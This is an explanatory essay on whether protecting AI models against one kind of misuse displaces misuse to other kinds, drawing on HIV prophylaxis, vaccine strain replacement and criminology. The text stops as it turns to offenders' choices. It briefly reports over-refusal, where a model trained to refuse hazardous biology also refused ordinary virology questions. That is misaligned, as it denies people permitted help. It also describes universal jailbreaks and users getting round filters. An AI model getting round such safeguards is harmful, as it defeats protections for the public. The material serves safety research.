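# Displacement of harm: whether protecting an AI model against one kind of misuse shifts misuse to others

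## What it means for harm to move between categories

Displacement of harm occurs when protecting against one kind of harm increases another. Criminologists worry that better locks on one street might send burglars to the next. The same worry applies to AI models, because the companies that build them guard against some kinds of misuse much more heavily than others.

In May 2025 the American company Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4 with new filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. The filters block a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that the measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN".

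If a filter that blocks help with pathogens works, other misuse, such as fraud and cyberattacks, might rise, stay the same or fall. It might rise because the person who was refused turns to something else, or because hardening the model against biological misuse has made it less resistant to other misuse. Evidence for one of these possibilities is easy to mistake for evidence for another, so the terms need careful definition.

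### How developers protect a model

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, in a stage called pretraining, and then from further training that shapes how it answers. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Safeguards are the technical measures a developer adds to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of the model.

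The baseline safeguard is refusal training. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it also declines similar requests that were not in the training data. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves the knowledge in its weights. The change is hard to confine to the targeted topic. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained a mid-sized open model to refuse hazardous biology questions. Its accuracy on a test of hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 1.9%, as intended, but its average on ordinary tests of biology, virology and non-science subjects also fell, from 79.7% to 47.9%. It refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. For displacement, the question is whether such training makes the model more or less likely to refuse harmful requests on neighbouring topics.

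A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that checks requests or answers and blocks those in a defined category. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists three areas covered by classifiers on the much stronger model Anthropic released in June 2026: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). The list does not include fraud. A request that triggers a classifier goes to a weaker model instead.

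The boundary of such a category is a policy decision, and it can move within weeks. At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost everything to do with biology. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Adding a classifier also doesn't change the main model's weights, so it can fail to guard against fraud but cannot make the model itself better at fraud or more willing to commit it.

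The remaining approach is to remove the knowledge itself, either through unlearning, which tries to remove it after pretraining, or through data filtering, which deletes the relevant text beforehand so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text from which they had removed documents about biological threats. They flagged suspect documents by keyword, and in the lighter version of the filter, a classifier then decided which of those to drop from the last stage of training. The resulting models knew little about the subject and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore that knowledge. Unlearning is more fragile, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that further training can rapidly undo it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

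O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities in their filtered models. Developers want this, but it presumably also means that a filtered model would write a scam letter as well as an unfiltered one. Filtering also didn't completely remove the targeted ability, since the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and the UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found one for every system it examined. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a single domain. A jailbreak that is universal for chemistry in this sense might not work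 on hacking requests.

A misuse class is a category of harmful use, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or fraud. No official list of these classes exists. HarmBench, a widely used set of test prompts, has seven. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) gives their sizes as copyright violations (100 prompts), cybercrime (67), misinformation (65), illegal activities (63), chemical or biological harm (56), harassment (25) and general harm (22). The choice of classes affects which shifts a study can detect. HarmBench puts chemical and biological harm in one class, so a shift from pathogens to poisons would not count as movement. Fraud has no class of its own, so a rise in it could go unnoticed in the total for a broader class.

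### Three claims and the evidence each needs

When people say that protecting a model against one misuse leaves others worse, they may mean any of three things.

People who say that harm has moved between categories may mean a coverage gap, which is a class of misuse that the protection never covered and that remains as exposed as before. Comparing classes of misuse on one model at one time is enough to show such a gap. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse, against ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other misuse, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's testing.

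Even a thirtyfold difference does not show that the work on biology harmed anything, because the other requests may already have taken ten minutes before that work began. The institute also suggests that some of the difference arises because a class of requests with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying honest users.

The stronger claim is that the defence changes the model in a way that raises or lowers its risk in a class the defence did not target. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after the defence is applied. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports these comparisons for 32 defended models, using risks that each defence was not meant to affect. Of the 166 comparisons, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change, and most of these changes increased the risk.

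That study groups risks into safety, fairness and privacy, so a typical finding concerns whether a model trained to be less biased leaks more personal data. This is a different question from whether a model hardened against bioweapons becomes more useful to a fraudster. In four cases where a risk had risen, the researchers also gave the undefended model a matching amount of harmless training, and the risk did not rise. Without this check, which is easy to skip in a before-and-after comparison, readers might have attributed to the defence an increase that any retraining would cause.

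Harm can also move through migration, when blocked misusers turn to another category of harm or to another model. Testing a model can't show whether this happens, because it depends on what blocked users do next. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI expects that an attacker whom one model refuses "is unlikely to give up and walk away" and will probably try several others, perhaps settling for something less severe. That seems likely, but it is a prediction that the leaderboard's tests of models can't confirm.

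Developers have better access to the relevant data because they can see their own users. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a company report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, with cases ranging from spyware vendors and state propaganda to research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so they can't be used to work out how many people moved to another category of misuse after being blocked in one.

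*Defining Displacement*, a criminology guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, limits the term "displacement" to changes that existing offenders make so that they can keep offending. New offenders who fill a vacancy count as replacement. By this standard, if AI-assisted fraud grows because new fraudsters have started using chatbots, that growth is not displacement, even if it starts the week after a biology filter goes live.

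Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false. A model can have a large coverage gap without anyone switching from well-defended kinds of misuse to poorly defended ones, because a person set on releasing a pathogen may have no interest in stealing card numbers. A defence can make a model more vulnerable to some other misuse without any misuser discovering the weakness. People can also switch to a class of misuse that the defence did not affect.

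Protecting against one harm can also reduce harms the protection does not target, which is called diffusion of benefits. The policing guide gives the example of a project against commercial burglary that also reduces shoplifting. Similarly, a developer that bans an account over weapons requests might also deprive its owner of a tool for fraud. A fall in another harm counts as diffusion only if the developer was not already working on that harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model handles requests for help with fraud and with planning violent attacks more safely than its predecessor, in a release that also strengthened protections against cyberattack. But OpenAI had worked on the model's safety across many kinds of request at once, so the improvement on fraud cannot be credited to the cyber defences.

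### The displacement rate

How much harm moves matters as much as whether any does. The displacement rate puts a number on it:

displacement rate = rise in unprotected harm ÷ fall in protected harm

Both changes are relative to what would have happened without the protection. In an invented example, a year without a filter would bring 100 units of the harm it targets and 200 units of other harms. With the filter, the same year brings 40 units of the targeted harm and 215 of the others. The targeted harm falls by 60 and the others rise by 15, so the rate is 15/60 = 0.25. The rise in other harms offsets a quarter of the reduction, leaving a net fall of 45 units.

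A displacement rate of zero means that no harm moved, however wide the coverage gap. At a rate of 1, the protection has achieved nothing overall, and above 1 it has made matters worse. A negative rate means that harm also fell in the categories the protection doesn't cover, which is called diffusion of benefits. Climate economists call the same ratio carbon leakage, which the United Nations panel on climate science defines as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them (IPCC, 2007).

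Crime researchers have a close relative, the weighted displacement quotient, which *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* introduced. The version in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* is:

WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R is the crime count in the protected area, D the count in the nearby area where crime might go, and C the count in a comparison area outside the project; b and a stand for before and after. If C stays constant, the invented numbers above give 15/(−60) = −0.25. The size is the same but the sign is reversed, so in the crime literature a negative number means displacement.

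The formula includes a comparison area because harm can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Americans reported losing about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, roughly 25% more than in 2024, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that an agency official told Congress reported losses had risen in each of the past six years. If a biology filter had launched at almost any point in that period, fraud would have risen afterward whether or not the filter contributed.

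The table keeps the observed figures from the invented example (40 units of harm in the protected category and 215 in the others) and changes only the assumption about how much harm the other categories would have had without the filter.

| Other harms without the filter | Other harms with the filter | Change the filter caused | Displacement rate | Net fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 215 | +35 | 0.58 | 25 |
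| 200 | 215 | +15 | 0.25 | 45 |
| 250 | 215 | −35 | −0.58 | 95 |

The same figure of 215 can mean serious displacement or a large bonus, depending on how much other harms would have grown anyway. If they would have grown by a quarter, as reported fraud losses did in 2025, the bottom row applies.

Nobody observes the figures in the left-hand column, so they have to be estimated from a comparison group. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* recommends tracking three places: the one that gets the protection, one where the harm could plausibly go, and a similar one that neither the protection nor its effects could reach. The third is the hardest to find for AI. The obvious control for a filtered model is a comparable model without the filter, but blocked users are most likely to turn to that kind of model, and if they do, the control is contaminated. Displacement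 is also harder to detect in larger totals. An extra 15 units is visible against 200 but would be too small to detect in national fraud statistics.

Applying the rate to AI raises two further difficulties. The first is that the rate counts every unit of harm equally, although a biological attack is much worse than a phishing email. The policing guide calls displacement benign when the new harm is less serious than the old, as when robbers turn to petty theft. A filter could therefore have a rate well above 1, counted by incidents, and still be worth having if the new misuse is less serious. The second difficulty is measuring the denominator. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* requires that crime has fallen in the protected area before anyone attributes displacement to the protection. Biological attacks are so rare that no one could observe such a fall,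 so a researcher would have to use a proxy, such as the number of weapons requests that get an answer. HIV prophylaxis, which protects against one infection but not others, is easier to start with because clinics can count both kinds of infection.

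## HIV prophylaxis and other sexually transmitted infections

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. It is usually a daily tablet of two drugs, tenofovir and emtricitabine. HIV carries its genes as RNA and must copy them into DNA to take over a human cell. The drugs block reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that does the copying, so a virus that enters a cell can't establish itself there.

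The tablet does nothing against chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis, because the bacteria that cause them don't need that enzyme. Hepatitis B is a virus that does need it and also responds to tenofovir, so "only HIV" is a slight simplification. A condom is a physical barrier and gives some protection against all of these infections.

PrEP protects against HIV but not against other sexually transmitted infections, and many people now use it. *Optimal testing frequency for sexually transmitted infections* (2026) reports that more than 80,000 people in Australia have started PrEP, about 56% of those eligible. This gap in protection is not evidence of displacement, since gonorrhoea was common long before PrEP. The worry was that people who no longer feared HIV would also stop using condoms, and that other infections would then spread faster than before.

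### Two senses of co-transmission

Strictly, co-transmission means that a single contact with a partner who has two infections passes on both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a contact carries a 10% chance of catching gonorrhoea and a 1% chance of catching HIV. PrEP reduces the HIV risk to nearly zero but does not change the gonorrhoea risk, so if the person catches gonorrhoea, PrEP did not cause it.

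*Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar case from a trial in England. A man who was still waiting for PrEP caught hepatitis C at around the same time as HIV, or shortly afterwards. PrEP would probably have prevented his HIV infection but not the hepatitis C.

In the loose sense, infections are co-transmitted when they spread by the same route, here sex without a condom, even if a person catches them from different partners or months apart. This is the sense that matters for displacement, because PrEP can change how often people have sex without condoms. If it leads them to do so more often, every infection that spreads this way, except HIV, spreads more easily.

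Gonorrhoea and chlamydia also make HIV easier to pass on, so a rise in either would do some harm to people who aren't on PrEP, including a few extra cases of HIV.

### How PrEP could change other infections

Risk compensation is riskier behaviour by people who feel protected. Von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Questioning risk compensation* that the psychological theory behind the term makes a much stronger claim, that people have a level of risk they are comfortable with and completely offset any safety measure to return to it. This strong version is wrong for PrEP, because HIV infections fall a great deal when they should not fall at all. A partial version remains possible, in which users keep most of the protection against HIV but give up some protection against other sexually transmitted infections.

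Some PrEP users do change their behaviour. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* found from a Madrid clinic's records on 110 users that condom use fell, but the number of partners and recreational drug use did not change. *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* (2025) associated PrEP with about 2.5 more condomless partners over six months among young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles.

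PrEP users would have more sexually transmitted infections than other people even if the tablet changed nobody's behaviour, because the people who take it are already at higher risk. Danish doctors, for example, prescribe it to men who have recently had condomless sex with more than one man, who have had a sexually transmitted infection in the past 24 weeks, or who have had sex on certain drugs. A comparison of users with non-users mostly reflects these differences.

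More testing can also increase recorded infections without any rise in actual infections. Clinics typically see PrEP users every three months and test them for other infections at these visits. Infections of the throat and rectum often cause no symptoms, so they go unrecorded without a test. If a group of men caught 100 infections a year both before and after starting PrEP, but clinics found 50 of them before and 70 after, recorded infections would rise by 40%.

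The same tests also lead to earlier treatment, so a man whose clinic finds his rectal gonorrhoea in March doesn't pass it on in April. Frequent testing can therefore raise the number of recorded infections while lowering the number that people catch.

### A simple model of spread

Whether condom loss or earlier treatment wins is a matter of arithmetic. In the simplest model of an infectious disease, the number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect is

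spread = chance of transmission per contact × contacts per month × months infected

Suppose condoms block 80% of transmission. If people use them in half of all sex acts, the average chance of transmission is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 of what it would be without condoms. If use drops to 30% of acts, it becomes 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76. The average chance of transmission therefore rises by about 27% (0.76/0.60 ≈ 1.27).

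If screening shortens the average infection by a third, spread falls to about 16% below its level before anyone took PrEP (1.27 × 0.67 ≈ 0.84), even though people use condoms much less.

| Condom use | Length of infection | Spread compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of acts | unchanged | 1.00 |
| 30% of acts | unchanged | 1.27 |
| 30% of acts | a fifth shorter | 1.01 |
| 30% of acts | a third shorter | 0.84 |
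| none | a third shorter | 1.11 |

Infections would have to become about 21% shorter to offset this fall in condom use, and 40% shorter if people stopped using condoms altogether. If infections became a third shorter and condom use was 30%, an 18% rise in the number of contacts would cancel the gain.

Small changes in spread can have large effects because an infection grows if each carrier passes it to more than one other person on average, and dies out if each passes it to fewer. At 1.1, the infection keeps growing. Multiplying that number by 1.27 raises it to about 1.4, which makes the infection grow much faster, while multiplying it by 0.84 lowers it to about 0.9, so the infection slowly dies out.

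The model is crude because it treats everyone alike and assumes that everyone gets the extra screening, when in reality only PrEP users do. A much more detailed simulation from 2017 followed 10,000 American men who have sex with men through their relationships and casual encounters over ten years. Its main scenario assumed that 40% of eligible men took PrEP, used condoms 40% less and were screened every six months. In that scenario, PrEP prevented 42% of gonorrhoea infections and 40% of chlamydia infections over the decade, according to *Success Story*, a summary from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Even when condom use fell by 80%, there were fewer infections than without PrEP.

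Combined gonorrhoea and chlamydia fell by two thirds, from 5.3 to 1.8 infections per 100 men per year. All of that benefit came from testing and treatment, since the simulated tablet had no effect on bacteria. Screening every three months halved the rate again. When the modellers assumed that none of the PrEP users completed treatment, the rate rose to 13.4, two and a half times the level without PrEP. Whether the simulated programme reduced or increased other infections therefore depended on whether users completed treatment.

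Two of the assumptions favour PrEP. The comparison without PrEP assumed no routine screening of men without symptoms, so adding screening could make a large difference. The main scenario also assumed that every man who tested positive completed his treatment; when only 75% did, the reduction was 39%.

Some evidence from real clinics counts against the optimistic result. *Recurrence of sexually transmitted infections is commonly found in a subpopulation*, a study of Austrian PrEP users, describes a randomised trial called Gonoscreen, which compared three-monthly screening with no screening in two groups of about 500 men on PrEP. Screening reduced chlamydia but not gonorrhoea. The reduction in chlamydia seems to have come from old infections that lingered in the unscreened men and were detected at successive visits. Once the researchers corrected for this, the two groups had similar rates.

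This counts against the model but does not refute it. Treating a man early protects his later partners more than it protects him. In a trial that randomises individuals, those partners may be in either group or in neither, so the comparison would miss most of the benefit. *A Prospective Incidence Study on Sexually Transmitted Infections and HIV* (2026) found that chlamydia and gonorrhoea each fell by about a quarter among 1,017 men screened every three months, most of whom used PrEP. But the study had no unscreened group, so the infections may have fallen because the men became more careful or for other reasons unrelated to screening.

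### What happened when people took PrEP

The early trials of PrEP were badly suited to detecting risk compensation. Half the participants received a placebo and nobody knew who had the real drug, so participants had little reason to take fewer precautions. McCormack and colleagues designed PROUD so that every participant knew whether he was receiving PrEP. They enrolled 544 men at 13 sexual health clinics in England and randomly assigned them to start PrEP at once or a year later.

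Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the deferred group. The rates were 1.2 and 9.0 infections per 100 person-years, a reduction of 86%. The difference was so large that in October 2014 the trial's steering committee had the clinics offer PrEP to all the men still waiting for it.

Clinics diagnosed at least one bacterial infection in 57% of the immediate group and 50% of the deferred group. But men in the immediate group came in more often to collect their PrEP prescriptions and averaged 4.2 screens, compared with 3.6 in the deferred group. After adjustment for the number of screens, the odds of a diagnosis were only 7% higher in the immediate group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups did not differ in rectal gonorrhoea and chlamydia, the best marker of receptive sex without a condom.

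The questionnaires gave weak evidence of risk compensation. After a year, 21% of the immediate group reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of the deferred group. The total number of partners was about the same in both groups.

These figures give a rough displacement rate, meaning the number of additional men with a bacterial infection for each HIV infection prevented. PrEP prevented about 7.8 HIV infections per 100 men per year. Before adjustment, about 7 more men per 100 had a bacterial infection, a rate of about 0.9. After adjustment, the excess is closer to 2 men per 100 and the rate about 0.2. The trial's 90% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from roughly 6 fewer men per 100 with an infection to 9 more, so the displacement rate could be from −0.8 to 1.2. "No significant difference" is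 therefore compatible both with a substantial diffusion of benefits, in which fewer men have bacterial infections, and with more than one additional man with a bacterial infection for every HIV infection prevented.

Even at the worst end of that range, HIV prophylaxis would be worthwhile, because antibiotics cure most cases of gonorrhoea, chlamydia and syphilis, while HIV requires lifelong treatment.

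A larger study in the Australian state of Victoria gives a more precise estimate but has a weaker design. Researchers followed 2,981 people on PrEP, nearly all of them gay or bisexual men, and had test results from before they joined for 1,378 of them. Among those 1,378, the combined rate of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis rose from 69.5 to 98.4 per 100 person-years, an increase of 41%. Adjusting for how often each person was tested reduced the increase to 12% (95% confidence interval 2% to 23%). More testing therefore accounted for about 70% of the apparent rise.

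Some participants in the Australian study had already used PrEP before joining, so joining changed little for them. Their adjusted rate rose by a statistically insignificant 5%, compared with 21% in people new to PrEP. Starting PrEP may have caused the larger rise, but people may also start PrEP when their sex lives are becoming riskier. The study had no group without PrEP, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

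von Schreeb and colleagues tried to separate them by looking at timing. They linked 1,326 PrEP users in the Copenhagen region to every relevant laboratory test in the region from 2019 to 2022. Infections rose from 35.3 to 81.2 per 100 person-years once people were on PrEP, and by 35% after adjustment for age and testing. But week by week, the rise began 10 to 20 weeks before the first tablet. A tablet can't cause infections that precede it. The researchers conclude that people seek PrEP during riskier periods of their lives.

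That conclusion is plausible, but the timing supports it less well than it seems. In Denmark, a recent sexually transmitted infection can qualify a person for PrEP. Some people therefore started PrEP because they had just had an infection, which alone would raise the infection rate in the months before. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the last six months before PrEP, the adjusted increase grew from 35% to 91%. They believe the true increase lies between the two figures, because the first analysis includes too many infections before PrEP and the second too few. Even if infections began to rise before people started PrEP, PrEP could still have increased them further.

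The Los Angeles study avoids most of the testing problem because it tested participants for gonorrhoea and chlamydia every six months, whether or not they were on PrEP. The men reported more condomless partners while on PrEP, but neither infection became more common. Earlier treatment may have offset the riskier behaviour, as in the model above, or the extra partners may have been no more likely to be infected than a random member of the public.

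### Women and sex workers

Almost all of this evidence comes from men who have sex with men. Female sex workers are a useful test case because clients often pay more for sex without a condom, so a woman who feels safe from HIV has a financial reason to agree to it.

Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Dakar, Senegal, reported in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*. They assigned 300 women to immediate referral for PrEP and 200 to later referral, then interviewed both groups three to eight months after the first group's referral. By then, 46% of the first group were taking PrEP, compared with 11% of the second.

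The trial found no sign of riskier behaviour. Referral raised the share of women who reported using a condom with all of their last three clients by 11 percentage points (confidence interval just under 1 to 21). The difference for the most recent client alone was 3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial usually provides, because the researchers could analyse only 308 of the 500 women and relied on what the women told them about condoms. Of the others, 95 refused the final interview or could not be found, and 97 had left sex work. To check the answers about condoms, the researchers asked the women how many statements on a list were true. Only some of the lists included a statement about condom use, so no woman had to reveal her own answer. Among women still waiting for PrEP, the estimate of condom use with the last client was about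 15 percentage points lower with this method than with direct questions. The apparent improvement could be false if women who had just heard a midwife's advice about condoms were more inclined to exaggerate. The study had no infection tests that could settle this.

The women's beliefs may be more informative. Only 38% of PrEP users thought they would be very unlikely to catch HIV from an infected client if they took PrEP without using a condom, compared with 91% if they used both. People who don't fully trust a new protection have little reason to drop the old one, and the researchers warn that condom use could fall as trust in PrEP grows.

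*Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections* (Mukasa, Kinuthia and colleagues, 2026) measured infections among 650 women at elevated risk of HIV who attended family planning clinics in Kenya. Over the following year, 19.2% of those who started PrEP at the outset had chlamydia or gonorrhoea, compared with 18.9% of those who declined it. After adjustment, the risk was 11% higher in the PrEP group, with an interval from 24% lower to 61% higher.

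The study's testing was unusually well protected against bias. The clinics collected urine from women in both groups but didn't test the follow-up samples until the study was over, and the women never received those results. Extra testing therefore could not inflate the count in the PrEP group, and the study's follow-up tests could not reduce it by prompting earlier treatment. But the women decided for themselves whether to take PrEP, and the study could not remove the effect of that choice. In the second half of the year, 6.0% of women who took PrEP consistently had infections, compared with 12.7% of non-users and 16.5% of those who took it on and off. These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the most likely explanation is that women who remember to take a daily tablet are also careful in other ways.

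Evidence from elsewhere in the region is less reassuring. *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men* (Afolabi, Arrey and Poudel, 2026) reviews 22 studies from West and Central Africa and reports risk compensation among men there. The review didn't grade the quality of the studies, so its finding is better treated as a reason for further research than as a measurement.

### Why the studies disagree

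The results of PROUD and the Australian cohort look more alike than the headlines suggest. People cite PROUD as proof that PrEP doesn't raise other infections, and the Australian cohort as proof that it does. The figures below are ratios, so 1.00 means no difference.

| Study | What it compared | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | men randomly assigned to PrEP now or later | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.78–1.46 |
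| Victoria | the same people before and after joining | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.02–1.23 |
| Denmark | the same people before and after starting | 2.15 | 1.35 | 1.18–1.56 |
| Kenya | women who started PrEP and women who declined | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.76–1.61 |

All four intervals include an increase of about 20%, though the English figures are odds ratios with a 90% interval and so aren't strictly comparable with the others. The Danish estimate of 1.91, which leaves out the last six months, doesn't fit an increase of that size. Much of the disagreement is about whether a modest increase reached statistical significance, which depends heavily on study size.

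Before-and-after studies are the most likely to exaggerate PrEP's effect on other sexually transmitted infections. Gonorrhoea and chlamydia were becoming more common in many places during these years, so the increase measured by following the same people from one year to the next includes part of that trend. PROUD avoids this problem because it compared two groups over the same months. However, it enrolled men between 2012 and 2014, when PrEP was new and few people had seen how well it worked. Later studies tend to find more risk compensation, as one would expect if it depends on confidence in PrEP.

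Adjusting for testing is less straightforward than it looks in the table. Genital gonorrhoea usually causes symptoms, so men see a doctor without waiting for a routine test, and extra screening finds few additional cases. A statistical correction that assumes it finds many subtracts too much. Von Schreeb and colleagues suspect this is why their adjusted figures show genital gonorrhoea falling by a third on PrEP, although the raw rate rose.

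In a study of 755 men in the US military, the estimated effect of PrEP on sexually transmitted infections depended heavily on the method of analysis. Blaylock, Ewers and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of sexually transmitted infections among U.S. military service members*, recorded 38.3 infections per 100 person-years on PrEP and about 14.5 off it. In their full statistical model, however, the risk was 79% lower on PrEP, and they conclude that entering PrEP care reduced infections overall.

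That conclusion doesn't follow from the model, which estimated a separate effect of PrEP for each type of infection, with genital gonorrhoea as the reference type. The main figure in such a model, here a 79% reduction, applies only to the reference type, and it matches the separate estimate for genital gonorrhoea. The estimates for gonorrhoea and chlamydia of the throat and rectum were all above 1, though none was statistically significant. Genital gonorrhoea is also the infection for which extra testing matters least.

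On balance, PrEP seems to cause little or no increase in other infections where clinics test regularly, though an increase of 10 or 20% is quite possible among men who have sex with men. Nobody has found an effect large enough to make PrEP a bad idea. These results come from PrEP delivered by clinics, with testing, treatment and advice. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if people bought the tablets online and never saw a doctor, and the model gives some reason for concern in that case.

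Infections were also spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. In Victoria, a quarter of the participants accounted for 76% of all infections. A 12% rise across the whole group could mean that most people didn't change their behaviour and a few changed it a lot, which would fit the small group in PROUD who reported ten or more condomless partners.

### Vaccines that cover only some strains

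HIV and gonorrhoea don't compete. A person can carry both, and preventing one doesn't make room for the other. By contrast, many of the roughly 100 types of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, live harmlessly in children's noses, where they compete for space.

The first pneumococcal vaccine for infants, which the United States introduced in 2000, covered seven types of the bacterium. Those types almost disappeared from vaccinated children, but others replaced them, and in many places the share of children carrying some pneumococcus hardly changed. Scientists call this strain replacement. Type 19A, which the vaccine didn't cover, became a leading cause of serious disease, and manufacturers included it in a thirteen-type vaccine in 2010.

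The displacement rate was close to 1 when measured by carriage, but far lower when measured by disease in young children, because most of the replacement types were less likely to invade the blood or the brain. Serious pneumococcal disease in young American children fell steeply and stayed down. Among older adults in England, however, growth in the types the vaccine didn't cover cancelled much of the gain.

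Unlike risk compensation, strain replacement needs no change in anyone's behaviour. It happens because the strains a vaccine targets had been holding the others back. Advice about condoms can limit risk compensation, but only a broader vaccine deals with pneumococcal type 19A.

### Doxycycline as a second protection

Another response is to add a second protection for what the first one misses. Doxycycline is a cheap antibiotic that kills the bacteria behind syphilis and chlamydia and some strains of gonorrhoea. In an approach called doxyPEP, people take a single dose within three days after sex without a condom.

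Doxycycline prophylaxis works well in men who have sex with men. In a San Francisco and Seattle trial reported in 2023, it cut bacterial infections by about two thirds among men already on PrEP. The effect was strongest for chlamydia and syphilis and weaker for gonorrhoea. In 2024, US health authorities began recommending it for men who have sex with men and transgender women with a recent infection. After San Francisco introduced it, chlamydia and early syphilis in these groups fell to about half the level expected from earlier trends, but gonorrhoea did not fall.

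A trial of doxycycline among young women in Kenya found no clear benefit. Hair samples suggested that most of the women had not taken the drug, so the trial is better evidence about getting people to use it than about whether it works in women.

The drawback of taking doxycycline preventively is antibiotic resistance. Doxycycline is a tetracycline antibiotic, and every dose favours bacteria that can survive the whole tetracycline family. In the United States, the share of sampled gonorrhoea strains carrying a gene for strong tetracycline resistance rose from under 10% in 2020 to more than 30% by early 2024. Doctors treat gonorrhoea with a different antibiotic, so these infections remain curable, but doxycycline will prevent fewer of them. The drug also acts on bacteria unrelated to sexually transmitted infections, such as the staphylococci that live on skin. If those become resistant, ordinary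 skin infections could be harder to treat, even in people who never took doxycycline preventively.

PrEP affects other infections mainly through users' behaviour and clinic visits. Doxycycline changes the bacteria themselves, and that change is closer to a side effect of the defence.

### What carries over to AI models

Condoms resemble broad protection, such as general refusal training, while PrEP resembles narrow protection, such as a biology classifier. Screening resembles monitoring, in which a developer looks for misuse that got through and closes the accounts used for it.

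The comparison suggests looking for risk compensation among AI developers, where people seldom look for it. PrEP protects the person who takes it, and that person may become less cautious. A biology filter protects the public, so the user whose requests it blocks has no reason to feel safer, but the developer might become less cautious. A company with a strong filter on its most dangerous category could decide to accept weaker refusal training, or to release the model sooner with less testing of everything else. An experiment on the filter alone would not detect this displacement, because it would result from the developer's choices.

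Changes in testing can distort counts of AI misuse in much the same way. If a developer installs a filter, hires more investigators and then reports more fraud on its platform, the extra fraud may consist of cases it used to miss. In Victoria, increased testing accounted for most of the apparent rise in infections. To correct for this, an outsider would need to know how many conversations the developer examined before and after the change, and how many bad ones it found each time. Monitoring also reduces harm only if someone acts on the results, just as screening in the simulation helped only when patients completed their treatment.

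A developer could copy PROUD's design by switching on a new filter for a random half of its accounts and for the other half a few months later, then comparing attempts at other kinds of misuse in the two groups. General trends in fraud would affect both groups equally. Users would not choose whether to have the filter, so the comparison would avoid the self-selection that affects the Danish and Kenyan studies, where people volunteered for PrEP. The main weakness would be that some people hold several accounts or use several companies' models. A developer would also be reluctant to leave half its users without a filter it believed to be necessary.

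The formula for spread applies less well to AI misuse. Infections pass from person to person, so a modest change in how long an infection lasts can decide whether an epidemic grows or dies out. Most misuse, such as fraud committed with a chatbot, doesn't spread from one user to the next. Jailbreaks are a partial exception because people share them, and the sooner a developer finds and blocks one, the fewer people it reaches.

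Strain replacement would require different kinds of misuse to suppress each other. This might happen when one person has limited time to pursue them, but there is no obvious reason why fewer bioweapons attempts by some people should allow more fraud by others.

The largest difference from AI misuse is that pathogens don't choose targets. Any displacement after PrEP has to come from the protected people, their clinics or the biology of the infections. But someone refused by a model can notice the refusal, work out what it covers and try something else, as burglars can.

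## How offenders respond when one target is protected

A burglar who meets a new lock can break it, try another house, switch to a different crime or give up. Criminologists long argued from theory about which to expect. A lock just sends offenders elsewhere if poverty or upbringing drives them to offend, but it prevents some crime if many of them offend only because they come across an easy chance.

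### The offender's choice

The second view treats the offender as someone who compares options and picks the best one. In its simplest form,

value of an option = chance of success × gain − cost

Committing an offence takes effort and time and risks punishment. Doing nothing is also an option, and for most people it is nearly always the best one.

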